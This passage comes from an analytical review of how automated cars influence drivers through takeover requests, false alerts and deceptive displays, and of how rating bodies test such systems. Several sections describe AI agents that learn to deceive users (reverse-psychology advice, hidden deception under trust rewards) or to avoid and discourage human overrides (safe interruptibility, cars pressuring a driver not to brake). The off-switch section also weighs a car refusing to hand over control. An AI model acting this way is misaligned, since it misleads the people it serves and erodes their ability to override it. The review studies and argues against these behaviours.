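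In the simulation, the human drivers had a θ of 0.6. A car that used this value had no collisions. A car that assumed θ was 1 edged forward only 1.45 units, when it needed 1.64 to persuade the drivers, and it collided with them in 20.3 per cent of encounters. The rate was that high partly because the simulation was crude and had the car go ahead without checking whether the other driver had waited. The simulated drivers also updated their beliefs by the model's own formula, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how people would respond.

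Li and colleagues fitted their lane-change model to recordings of real traffic, and adding communication to the model reduced its prediction error by up to 20 per cent for lane changes that drivers had to make. This suggests that drivers read one another's movements, but it doesn't show that they would read their own car's movements the same way. Unlike someone in another car, who sees only the vehicle's motion, the person inside is responsible for supervising it and also has displays, sounds, the feel of the steering wheel and a memory of the car's earlier mistakes.

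### What false alerts do to later responses

A false alert can matter a great deal if it is a driver's first. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, had 80 people drive on a simulated motorway. The car told each driver three times to make way for an emergency vehicle. If the alert was true, the vehicle caught up about 18 seconds later. Only the first alert was false for half the drivers, and only the second was false for the rest.

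| | First alert false | First alert true |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the first emergency vehicle | 8.45 s | 1.58 s |
| Delay to the second emergency vehicle | 3.95 s | 3.6 s |

Drivers who had already received a false alert held up the first emergency vehicle for almost seven seconds longer than drivers who had not. By the last alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the two groups did about equally well.

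A simple Bayesian model predicts this pattern. Suppose drivers start as if they had already experienced one true and one false alert, so they put the chance that an alert is true at one half. A false alert lowers it to one third. A true alert then restores it to one half, the same as for a driver who got the true alert first and the false one second. The pattern may have other explanations, and these alerts were not takeover requests, since the participants were already steering. But the pattern suggests that a car's first few signals matter most.

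Other evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites repeated findings that false alarms make people less likely to respond, but also simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even though more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. Both can be true, because drivers might respond more slowly to an unreliable warning than to a perfect one, but still faster than they would with no warning.

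Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, studied actual takeover requests. They put 30 people in a simulated car with conditional automation, where a small humanoid robot described events on the road and asked them to take over. The robot gave half the participants only accurate information, while for the rest, one in three pieces of information about an event was wrong. Each person completed two drives, first with the robot explaining its requests unprompted, then with it explaining them only if asked.

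Drivers took back control an average of 1.54 seconds after an accurate robot finished its request and 2.45 seconds after an inaccurate one did. Taylor and colleagues think that drivers who had heard wrong information spent longer checking the road. At 108 km/h, a car travels 27 metres in that extra 0.9 seconds. Checking may be sensible if the car is often wrong, but it uses up some of the time available to take over.

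The results on compliance are much weaker. Drivers refused only 9 of 240 requests. Those with the inaccurate robot complied significantly less often, but only on the drive where explanations were optional. The published statistics are consistent with four of the 15 drivers in that group refusing at least once on that drive and nobody in the other group refusing. Participants knew they could refuse, and the car avoided the obstacle if they did, so refusing was safer than it would be on a road.

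The drivers with the inaccurate robot heard wrong details about the road, which is different from receiving a request when no takeover was needed. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) describes an experiment with false requests. One group received four false requests out of eight, the same proportion as in the persuasion example. The researchers used the false requests to create different levels of trust so they could try to predict trust from drivers' physical responses.

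### How far people follow a car's suggestions

Persuasion theory predicts a sharp threshold: drivers either follow every signal of a given accuracy or ignore them all. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, provide data on whether people behave this way. They first asked 315 people in China to rate the outcomes of following or ignoring a car's advice, from −10 to +10. These are the average ratings for a junction where another vehicle might be coming, assuming the car's advice is always right:

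| | Car advises giving way | Car advises going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Driver gives way | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Driver goes ahead | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If the advice is right with probability p, the expected value of each choice is p times the rating for the advice given plus (1 − p) times the rating for the opposite advice. Suppose the car advises going ahead. At 90 per cent accuracy, going ahead is worth 2.10 and giving way 0.78, so the driver should follow the advice. At 60 per cent, going ahead is worth 0.08 and giving way 2.38, so the driver should give way. With these ratings, the driver should follow advice to go ahead only if the car is right at least 79 per cent of the time, but should follow advice to give way even at 60 per cent.

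The researchers then had 54 people make such decisions in a driving simulation by pressing keys. A voice announced that the car's accuracy was 60, 90 or 99 per cent, and participants never found out whether a decision had been right. Persuasion theory assumes a similar situation, in which people know the rule and trust the announcement. Participants followed the car's suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, with a clear increase between 60 and 90 per cent. But the share of suggestions they followed was always below the stated accuracy. Given the average ratings, they should have followed every suggestion about the junction when the stated accuracy was 90 per cent.

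Averages could hide sharp thresholds that differ from person to person, but other research also suggests that many people have no sharp threshold. Weibull and colleagues describe laboratory work in which participants adjusted how often they responded to an alarm based on its reliability. In one study, only a tenth of participants responded either to every alarm or to none.

If drivers did the same with takeover requests, the three-sevenths rule would be dangerous. Half its requests are false, so suppose drivers responded to a random half of all requests. They would then take over in 30 per cent of cases, no more often than with truthful requests, but half of those takeovers would be needless. In another 15 per cent of cases, the driver would leave the car in control when it couldn't cope.

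Time pressure makes decisions worse still. The participants with no deadline took an average of 3.5 seconds to decide, and their choices were worth 15.4 per cent less than the best possible, according to the survey ratings. In a second experiment, another 54 people had a deadline and a car that was 90 per cent accurate. The shortfall was 24.4 per cent with 2.5 seconds to decide, 38.4 per cent with 1.5 seconds and 48.8 per cent with half a second. One participant said there was only time to press the key for whatever the voice suggested, and a driver in that position isn't working out how often the car makes false requests.

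Zhang and colleagues also tried adding beeps only before suggestions in situations where people tended to choose badly. With these selective beeps, the eight participants achieved 79.0 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 40.5 per cent when every suggestion came with beeps and 29.0 per cent when none did. One participant said constant beeping made them indifferent to it. The selective beeps seem to have worked partly because they were rare enough to be informative. But participants made correct choices only 4.3 per cent more often than with constant beeping, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group.

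## Which ways of influencing a driver can be justified?

Selective beeps can change what people do without telling them anything false. A designer could go further and create a false impression to keep the driver safe. According to one game model, this could slightly improve safety between two cars at a junction, as long as people believe what they are shown. It is less suitable for a car's own driver, who uses the same system every day and can learn that it misleads. In most cases, a true warning would also work.

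### Four ways to warn about the same cones

Suppose again that a car has a 60 per cent chance of getting past the cones on its own, but its driver thinks the chance is 98 per cent. The car's designers could choose among four practices.

| Practice | What the car does | What the driver then believes | If the driver learns how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a limit | Announces that it can't steer without lane markings | The truth | The warning still works |
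| Choosing when to disclose it | Holds the same announcement until a lorry has passed | The truth, a few seconds late | It works if the driver accepts the reason for waiting |
| Acting readably | Slows in the same way at every stretch without markings | The truth, once the pattern is familiar | It works better |
| Giving a false impression | Reports a camera fault that doesn't exist | Something false | It may stop working |

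At 108 km/h, waiting three seconds for the lorry uses up 90 of the 400 metres. That may be worthwhile if the driver would otherwise swerve into the lorry. A delay meant only to reduce the number of takeovers is harder to defend, even if every word of the eventual message is true. A delayed warning passively allows a false belief to continue rather than causing one, a distinction that Esposito, Rossi and colleagues cite in *RoboLeaks*, a paper on deception by social robots.

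Exaggerating the risk, like the false requests discussed earlier, adds nothing here if the driver believes true warnings. It could help if the driver doubted them, or cared about different things from the designers. Suppose, in the earlier payoff example, that the driver would lose 100 in a crash and the people working behind the cones would lose another 200. At a risk of 3 per cent, a selfish driver leaves the car in control, because an expected loss of 3 is less than the 5 for taking over. The expected loss is 9 when the workers are included, so a false claim that the risk was 10 per cent would do some good by getting the driver to take over. But the car could also protect the workers by slowing down, without deceiving the driver.

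### The case for benevolent deception

In *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?*, Liu, Sun and Tian (2025) define benevolent deception as deliberately causing a false belief mainly to benefit the person deceived, or both parties. They studied external displays that show other road users what an automated car is about to do. In their scenario, an automated car is going straight on at a junction, and an oncoming human driver wants to turn left across its path.

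They fitted a signalling game to 484 such encounters, filmed from above at a junction in Shanghai, and calculated that in 40 of them (8.3 per cent) a false display would lengthen the time between the two cars crossing the same point. In 28 of these, the automated car signals that it will give way but then goes first. The human driver was going to wait anyway, but now expects the car to cross slowly, so brakes harder and leaves a larger gap. In the other 12, the car signals that it will go first but gives way, and a driver who was going to turn anyway hurries through.

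The deception works only on drivers who do the opposite of what the display invites. A driver who believed "I want to yield" would turn into the car's path. The model is supposed to pick out encounters where this won't happen, but its predictions of drivers' strategies were right only 83.3 per cent of the time. The benefit is also small. In encounters with a gap of less than three seconds, deception raised the average gap from 2.12 to 2.23 seconds when the automated car went first, and from 1.68 to 1.98 seconds when the human driver did.

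Liu and colleagues then had 24 people make the left turn in virtual reality, after warning half of them that the display might be false. Among the unwarned drivers, the average gap was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with a truthful one and 3.40 with one that could deceive. The truthful display thus achieved about four-fifths of the improvement seen with the potentially deceptive one. The researchers point to six drivers whose average gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the potentially deceptive one. The overall averages imply that the gap shrank for the other six, from about 3.6 seconds to 3.2, so the overall difference between the two displays could easily be chance.

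The warning had a larger effect on trust. Unwarned drivers rated their trust at 8.3 out of 10 for the truthful display and 8.1 for the one that could deceive. Warned drivers rated them 5.2 and 4.6. Warned drivers also took longer to clear the junction than with no display, although they left larger gaps than unwarned drivers when the display was truthful. Liu and colleagues say they do not advocate deception, and they conclude that displays should be truthful.

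### Why a car's own driver is different

A driver turning left may never meet that automated car again, but the car's own driver has to predict what it will do at the next hazard. A lie can make those predictions less accurate even if nobody discovers it. For example, someone who took over because the car reported a camera fault that didn't exist may conclude that the car can handle traffic cones whenever its cameras are working.

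Drivers may also learn to recognize the deception. Esposito and colleagues describe research in which a robot's obviously deceptive movements fooled people at first but lost their effect as people adapted. Subtler or changing movements kept people unsure of the robot's intentions. That uncertainty might make a game more interesting, but it would make a car harder to supervise.

*The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) reports an experiment with a robot that playfully deceived people while handing them an object. People enjoyed this more than a straightforward handover and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but also as less reliable, less transparent and less safe. The setting was very different from a car on a motorway, but drivers have to judge reliability and safety.

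A driver might take a long time to discover that a car gives deliberately false warnings, because someone who takes over after one never sees whether the car would have coped. But owners also read the news and talk to one another. In Liu's experiment, hearing that a display might be deceptive lowered people's trust in it even when it never was. Public exposure of a single deliberately false warning could therefore lower trust in true warnings among all owners of that make.

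### How a robot learns to give bad advice

Software can also deceive people without anyone intending it to. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a human partner whether to wear heavy protective gear at each one. The robot's reward depended only on the person's health and the time taken.

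In the model, the person's trust is the probability that they follow the robot's advice. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does when they don't follow it. In the disuse model, the person uses their own judgement, while in the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot advised. The table shows how often the person would make the right choice if their own judgement were right 60 per cent of the time.

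| Trust | If not following the advice, the person | After good advice | After bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | uses their own judgement | 92% | 12% |
| 0.8 | does the opposite | 80% | 20% |
| 0.2 | uses their own judgement | 68% | 48% |
| 0.2 | does the opposite | 20% | 80% |

Bad advice gives the better result only when trust is low and the person does the opposite of what the robot advises. The robot manipulates people because it assumes they behave this way and its reward doesn't include honesty. A trust level of 0.2 is then as useful to the robot as one of 0.8, and it can gain by lowering trust. In the simulation, good advice adds 10 to a count of good experiences, while bad advice adds 20 to a count of bad ones. If both counts start at 50, good advice raises trust from 50 to 55 per cent. Bad advice lowers it to 42 per cent, which makes the person 58 per cent likely to do the opposite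 next time and so slightly easier to steer.

Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but this study had no human participants. The assumption also seems unlikely to hold for takeovers, since a driver who distrusts the car's driving would probably not respond to its request for help by leaving it in control. The team also does worse when the assumption is wrong. When trust started low and the simulated people used their own judgement, a robot that expected them to do the opposite scored −809 on average, compared with −711 for a robot that expected them to use their own judgement.

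### Rewarding trust instead of honesty

Guo and colleagues tried to correct the manipulation by adding a bonus for advice that turned out to be right. The bonus made the robot honest in most situations while several sites remained. But it shrank as the mission went on, and by the last site it was almost zero and no longer had this effect. The bonus also lowered the average score from −768 to −833 when trust started low and people actually did the opposite of what the robot advised.

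*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) tried a different reward in a simulated card game. An opponent puts cards face down and says what they are, and the robot advises its teammate whether to challenge the claim as a lie. The robot has the correct answer, but the teammate doesn't know this. If the teammate challenges the opponent, the cards are turned over and the teammate sees whether the robot's advice was good. Otherwise, the cards stay face down and the teammate's trust doesn't change.

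A robot rewarded only for the team's results often misled teammates who distrusted it. The researchers then added a reward for trust that applied when trust was low. (This follows the paper's equation and results section, though one passage has the reward apply when trust is high.) The table shows how many times the robot successfully used misleading advice on a distrustful teammate.

| | Rewarded for results only | Also rewarded for trust |
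|---|---|---|
| Opponent cheating, so the cards expose the bad advice | 3,484 | 192 |
| Opponent honest, so the bad advice stays hidden | 454 | 1,468 |

Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. Total deception fell by more than half, but hidden deception more than tripled. The new reward penalised the robot for losing trust, so it penalised deception only when it was detected.

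Something similar could happen in a car, although nobody has tested this. If a car falsely signals that all is well, a near miss may reveal that the signal was false. But after a needless takeover request, the driver never learns what the car would have done, so a reward based on drivers' trust would do little to discourage such requests. Guo's bonus is a better starting point because it depends on whether the advice was right.

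### Actions that drivers can learn to predict

*When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies how predictable a machine should be when people have to learn its strategy by watching it. In the main example, an automated car and a human driver meet repeatedly at a junction. The automated car scores 2 if it goes and the human stops, and 0 if it stops. If both go, it has to brake hard and scores −8.

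Given the human's payoffs in this example, the human does best to stop if the automated car stops more than half the time. If people know the probability p that the car stops, the car's average score is 2(1 − p) whenever p is above 0.5. The car would score 0.8 if it stopped 60 per cent of the time, 0.5 at 75 per cent and 0.2 at 90 per cent.

But people have to estimate p from what they have seen. If the 60 per cent car happens not to stop the first time, a driver may decide that it never stops and that there is no point in waiting for it. The researchers prove that the average loss from such mistakes at encounter k is at most

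C × √(2p(1 − p)/(k − 1))

The constant C depends on the payoffs and on how people respond to their estimates. The loss shrinks with experience and disappears after the first encounter if the car always does the same thing.

To test this, Karabag and colleagues had 24 people drive up to the junction in a simulator. Each person experienced two versions of the automated car, 15 times each. The versions that stopped 75 and 90 per cent of the time scored higher than the one that stopped 60 per cent of the time, although the 60 per cent version was better in theory. The 60 per cent version's average score was negative, so a car that always stopped would also have scored higher.

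This is some evidence for making a car's actions easy to predict, but only about eight people encountered each version, and they were supervising their own driving, not the automated car's. Predictability can also become a disadvantage once people have learned the rule. In simulations of randomly generated games, the strategies designed for people who already knew them began to perform better after about 45 encounters. A driver might take years to receive 45 takeover requests, so early encounters probably matter more in a car.

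Machines don't always do better when people understand them. The cars that stopped less than half the time scored better than they would have if people had known their strategy. But Karabag and colleagues prove that when two players have nearly the same interests, a completely predictable strategy can come close to the best possible result. A driver approaching roadworks wants to avoid a crash and the car is designed to avoid one, so making the car predictable should reduce its performance only a little.

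A rule can be fixed in the software and still look random to people. Karabag and colleagues give the example of a car that decides whether to stop based on its exact distance, which a pedestrian can't judge. By the same reasoning, a car's signals would be hard to learn if it chose them using a hidden estimate of the driver's trust. The driver might feel a firm tap of the brakes at the cones one day and nothing at identical cones the next.

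### When takeovers count against the software

Suppose a company treats takeovers as failures and sets the penalty for each one at 50 instead of 5. Leaving the car in control at the cones has an expected loss of 40, so the software can now reduce its expected loss by discouraging the driver from taking over, perhaps with a calm display.

An objective that counts only crashes under automation has the opposite effect. Suppose the car has a 2 per cent chance of crashing on a difficult bend, and a driver who takes over in a hurry has a 4 per cent chance. Handing over doubles the risk of a crash but reduces the risk counted against the maker from 2 per cent to zero. A maker concerned about liability might therefore prefer the car to hand over early. Both examples are inferences from the arithmetic, and the crash investigations described earlier do not suggest that any manufacturer uses such objectives.

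Software that learns from experience can acquire a similar incentive without an explicit penalty. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, even though its designers value the outdoor work more. A safely interruptible agent would eventually learn to act as if nobody would interrupt it again.

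Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the next action the agent actually takes, even if a person forced it. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1, the best next action is worth 10, and a person overrides the agent and forces one worth 2. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning moves its estimate towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and Sarsa towards 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Sarsa can therefore learn to avoid situations in which people override it. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

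*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) uses two self-driving cars on a narrow road as an example, though the paper isn't about takeovers in cars. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. The cars' software is rewarded for speed, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. In the paper's words, the cars "manipulate Adam into never braking". His override still works, but he is now too afraid to use it, even on snow.

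This thought experiment shows that making each car safely interruptible by itself may not be enough. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that cars learning separately can avoid the problem if they detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their training.

### Four conditions for influencing a driver

These arguments suggest four design conditions, each of which faces a serious objection.

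**True content.** Whatever the car conveys, in words or through its movements, should bring the driver's beliefs closer to the truth. The AutonoDrive training materials contained nothing false and still made people overconfident, so literal truth isn't enough. A driver tired of false alarms may ignore a true warning, and in a single emergency a lie could be justified if exaggerating the danger might be the only way to get their hands on the wheel in time. But the car can often slow down instead, and a manufacturer has to choose a policy for every car and every day. A policy of exaggerating would make drivers less likely to believe the next true warning.

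**Stable meaning.** A signal should mean the same thing every time, whoever is driving. But drivers differ, and people stop noticing signals that never change or come too often. Designers can address much of this by changing how a signal is delivered without changing its meaning. A car can issue a takeover request earlier or more loudly when the driver is watching a film, as long as the request always means that the driver needs to take over.

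**An override that always works.** *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses when a machine that serves a person's interests would let that person switch it off. The machine has a reason to do so only if it is unsure what the person wants, and less reason if the person behaves irrationally. By this logic, a car that is confident its drunk driver wants to get home alive should sometimes refuse to hand over control. The crash in Katy, where the driver overrode the software by flooring the accelerator, shows that overriding the software can be dangerous. A reasonable compromise is to let the car check whether an input is deliberate, as the rules on steering thresholds for drowsy drivers already do, but not whether the decision is wise. A drunk driver could still take control on purpose.

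In Orseau and Armstrong's theory of safe interruptibility, the agent ignores some interruptions during learning so that it explores enough, and the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. No car on a public road should ignore interruptions, so this kind of learning would have to take place in simulation.

It is hard to design a training objective that doesn't penalise justified takeovers, because once the driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Removing the penalty altogether would encourage the software to hand over at the slightest doubt. Ignoring takeovers during training would waste information, since the driver may have seen something that the car missed. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, notes that developers use human overrides as feedback to improve a system. Training should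 use takeovers to correct the car's driving without teaching it to prevent them.

Designers can keep a small penalty for handing over that reflects the real inconvenience to the driver, such as the 5 in the example, and count a crash equally whoever is driving. On the bend, the expected loss would then be 9 for handing over and 2 for staying in control, so the software would keep driving. At the cones, assuming the driver can take over safely, the expected loss would be 5 for handing over and 40 for staying in control, so the software would ask the driver to take over.

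## How can this kind of automation be tested?

A manufacturer that gives its software a sensible objective still has to find out how the software affects drivers, and testing one takeover can't show that. The software adapts to the driver while the driver learns from the car, so a system that is safe on the first day may be less safe two months later. Existing safety ratings cover a car's alerts, driver monitoring and steering, but not what ordinary drivers think the car can do.

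### Why one takeover is not enough

Suppose a driver treats every merging lorry that the car handles as evidence about how it will cope with roadworks. As in the earlier model of false alerts, the driver starts as if they had seen one success and one failure. After n more successes, they put the probability that the car will cope at (n + 1)/(n + 2). In the payoff example, the driver takes over at the roadworks if this probability is below 95 per cent.

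After five merges, a driver on a short test drive believes the car has an 86 per cent chance of success, so the driver takes over at the cones and the car appears safe. After 40 merges, perhaps a few weeks of commuting, the belief is 98 per cent and the same driver leaves the car in control, although its true chance of getting past these cones is still 60 per cent.

Adaptive software can make this worse. If it learns over the same weeks that its warnings mostly cause needless takeovers, it may warn less often. Each change can be reasonable on the easy roads where it developed, but the driver then reaches the cones trusting the car more and less likely to be warned. A test with a new car and a new driver would miss both changes.

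### How trust changes over repeated drives

In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) measured trust before, during and after a series of failures. They recruited 72 people for a simulator study and analysed data from 50 after excluding invalid sessions. Each person attended one session of about 90 minutes and took four drives of about five minutes each with conditional automation. On every drive, the car began following the vehicle ahead too closely. On two drives, a message told the driver to brake when a collision was less than five seconds away. On the other two, the car gave no warning.

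Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one. The share of people who said they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74 per cent before the drives to 28 per cent afterwards. Answers to ten of the 12 statements about trust changed by a statistically significant amount, although two of those changes were negligible in size. One of the two was in people's confidence in their own ability to take over, so the failures mainly damaged their confidence in the car.

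All four drives included a failure, and the study had no comparison group without failures, so part of the fall in trust may have been a reaction to the simulator. The paper also doesn't report how well people took back control, so it can't show whether those who lost trust supervised the car better.

People who use a system repeatedly without such frequent failures seem to change in the opposite direction. In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, 30 people used conditional automation in a simulator over six sessions and could do what they liked while the car drove. They came to trust it more, felt less need to monitor it, and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that needed both hands. Since handheld devices delay drivers, this is a reason to expect slower takeovers, but it doesn't show that these drivers' takeovers got worse.

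*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) helps explain the difference. In that study, takeovers and malfunctions lowered trust, but it recovered as the car kept driving without errors. Telling people about the system beforehand could prevent the drop. Correa-Jullian's participants answered their final questionnaire soon after a fourth failure, when trust was probably near its lowest. Owners may go weeks without a failure, long enough for their trust to recover.

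*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), another simulator study, also found that higher trust went with less attention to monitoring, and it calls for research that follows drivers over time. A realistic test therefore needs long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. If every drive contains a failure, participants will probably be warier than people who own cars with this automation.

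### Simulated drivers, simulators and real roads

No single method can cover rare hazards, real people and months of use.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated drivers | Many driver types and rare hazards, at little cost | Only includes responses that someone has modelled |
| Driving simulator | Real people can face identical hazards and silent failures | No real danger, and people expect something to happen |
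| Wizard-of-Oz drive | Real roads, with automation that need not exist yet | Few drivers, and a hidden person does the driving |
| Test track | Real brakes, steering and alerts | Short, scripted drives, often with expert drivers |
| Monitored road use | Ordinary owners' habits over months | Serious failures are rare, and beliefs are not recorded |

Researchers in this field have used simulated drivers for quite some time. Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) wanted to reduce the need for road tests, citing an estimate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to match the reliability of human drivers. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, they simulated up to 30 vehicles on a three-lane motorway. Each simulated driver knew only roughly how far away nearby cars were and whether they were approaching, and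 chose whether to speed up, brake, change lanes or carry on.

The drivers differed in how far they reasoned about one another. A level-0 driver reacts by reflex, for example braking hard when the car in front is close and getting closer. A level-1 driver assumes everyone else is level-0 and chooses the best response, while a level-2 driver assumes the others are level-1. The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find these responses. They then put two automated driving systems into this traffic to compare their safety and performance, and used the same method to tune one system's settings.

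This work was about drivers in other cars, but testers could use the same idea for a car's own driver. A level-0 driver might take over whenever the car brakes firmly. Level-1 software would learn to brake firmly to prompt a takeover, and a level-2 driver would realise this and might ignore the braking. Jeevanandam and Jain's models of individual drivers could make these simulated drivers more realistic, as could Zhang and colleagues' data on how people respond to a car's suggestions.

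Tests should simulate drivers with a different model from the one the car uses to predict people. In the junction simulation by Peng and colleagues, collisions occurred when the car overestimated how much drivers believed its signals. A test that used only drivers who matched the car's assumptions would have missed those collisions.

Researchers can also use virtual reality to study how people learn. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) examines how drivers adapt over several takeovers that they start without a request from the car.

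Monitoring cars on the road is the best way to study long-term habits, but only if the data show what the automation was doing. That depends partly on what the law requires cars to record. IIHS has used claims data from insurers that cover 85 per cent of private passenger vehicles in the United States, but the data don't show whether partial automation was on during a crash.

### What the IIHS ratings measure

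IIHS rates the safeguards in partially automated cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In one scripted test from its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), the driver looks down at the centre of the steering wheel while holding a foam block about the size of a phone. To get a good rating for attention reminders, the car must alert the driver in two ways, such as a light and a sound, within ten seconds. It must also add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds.

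In other tests, the driver covers the monitoring camera, drapes a cheesecloth over their face or unbuckles the seat belt. IIHS also checks whether lane centring stays on when the driver steers slightly to one side. Testers repeat almost every test three times and use the worst result.

IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reported that of 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The table shows some of the category ratings from IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

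| System | Overall | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Cooperative steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Acceptable | Marginal | Good | Good |
| GM Super Cruise | Marginal | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
| Ford BlueCruise | Poor | Acceptable | Good | Good |
| Tesla Autopilot | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |

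IIHS tested BlueCruise in a Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and no system scored higher for driver monitoring. The crashed cars may have had different software from the test car. But the test would not have shown that brief glances at the road could prevent an alert, because the test driver looks down continuously.

The tests also can't show how a car and its driver adapt to each other. Between most trials, the test driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it and starts it again. This makes the trials comparable but leaves no time for the software or the driver to adapt. IIHS has surveyed owners about their beliefs, as described earlier, but their answers don't count towards the ratings.

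### What Euro NCAP measures

Euro NCAP, a car safety organisation backed by several European governments, includes what drivers are told in its ratings. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points for driver engagement, split equally between consumer information, the status display, driver monitoring and how well the car shares steering with the driver. A system with "assist" in its name gets ten points for its name, and one with "auto" or "pilot" gets none. Testers also check whether advertisements and handbooks make the system's limits clear.

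Some of the tests address problems seen in crashes and surveys. A car can earn up to six points for detecting repeated short glances away from the road, as in the San Antonio crash. It can earn 20 for how it responds to the driver's steering. For these points, lane centring must keep helping while the driver steers around a pothole within the lane. Most owners in the IIHS survey expected their car to do this, including many whose cars didn't.

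Euro NCAP also tests whether a car can detect some of its own limits by covering a sensor while the system is on. For full marks, the system must normally switch off within two minutes and display a warning within five minutes, unless the manufacturer can show that the car works equally well without that sensor.

Euro NCAP's protocol penalises cars that help a lot without keeping the driver engaged. A car's score for assistance competence is the lower of its scores for driver engagement and quality of assistance, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 40 for engagement gets 40. Euro NCAP then adds a score of up to 100 points for safety backup, which covers collision avoidance, sensor failures and drivers who fall asleep or stop responding.

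A strong backup can still make up for poor engagement. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) reports results for nine cars, from before the current protocol. These are three of them:

| Car | Grade | Assistance competence | Safety backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porsche Macan | Very good | 85% | 92% |
| Volvo EX30 | Moderate | 62% | 72% |
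| Tesla Model S | Moderate | 30% | 94% |

The Tesla got the same grade as the Volvo, which scored less than half as much for competence. Euro NCAP criticised the name Autopilot, Tesla's promotional material and the car's steering, which resisted the driver and then switched off. These grades are separate from the car's star rating. Since 2026, however, a car with assisted driving has had to score at least half marks for both driver monitoring and shared steering to earn any driver monitoring points towards its stars.

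Neither organisation's tests measure drivers' beliefs directly. Euro NCAP testers judge whether a brochure is misleading, but they don't ask ordinary drivers who have read it what they think the car can do. A car that used its signals to make drivers overconfident could score well if its alerts and displays met the requirements. Euro NCAP already asks manufacturers to describe how their monitoring changes in assisted driving and to provide evidence for any other method they claim keeps drivers engaged. It could also ask them to describe any model of the driver's beliefs that the car uses.

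### A test for strategic influence

A better test would compare the same car with its driver model on and off, and measure drivers' beliefs as well as their takeovers. This design is a proposal based on the weaknesses of earlier studies, not an established procedure.

Testers could begin without any human drivers. They would give the software the same approach to the cones many times, keeping speed, gaze and posture fixed and varying only the driver's history. For example, the driver might have had three false alarms this week in one version and none in another. If the car brakes differently or chooses a different signal, the testers would then check whether a predicted change in the driver's beliefs caused the difference.

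The next stage would assign people at random to three groups:

- **Model on:** the car chooses its signals using its estimate of the driver's beliefs.
- **Model off:** the car responds to the road and the driver's gaze, but not to estimated beliefs.
- **Copied signals:** each driver gets the signals that the software chose for somebody in the first group.

The third group tests whether the car needs to model each driver's beliefs, a question that the experiments by Chen and Sheng left open. The car doesn't need to do this if drivers do equally well with signals chosen for somebody else.

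Each participant would drive at least six times over several weeks and meet the same hazards at the same points. Most of the driving would be uneventful. A failure without warning would come in the last session, because participants who have already experienced one will be watching for another.

At random moments, the simulator would pause, hide the road and displays, and ask the driver some questions:

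- Who is steering, and who is controlling the speed?
- Would the car keep steering if you braked now?
- Out of 100 roadworks like the next one, how many would the car get through alone?

The car's logs and mode-transition rules provide the correct answers to the first two. For the third, testers would run the same roadworks hundreds of times in simulation without a driver. If the car gets through 60 per cent of the time and the driver says 98, the driver's estimate is 38 percentage points too high. Testers should report overestimates and underestimates separately, because an estimate 38 points too high and another 38 points too low would average out to no error.

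Asking drivers who is steering may prompt them to check more often. Each group should therefore include some drivers who get no questions until the end, so testers can see whether the questions changed how the others drove.

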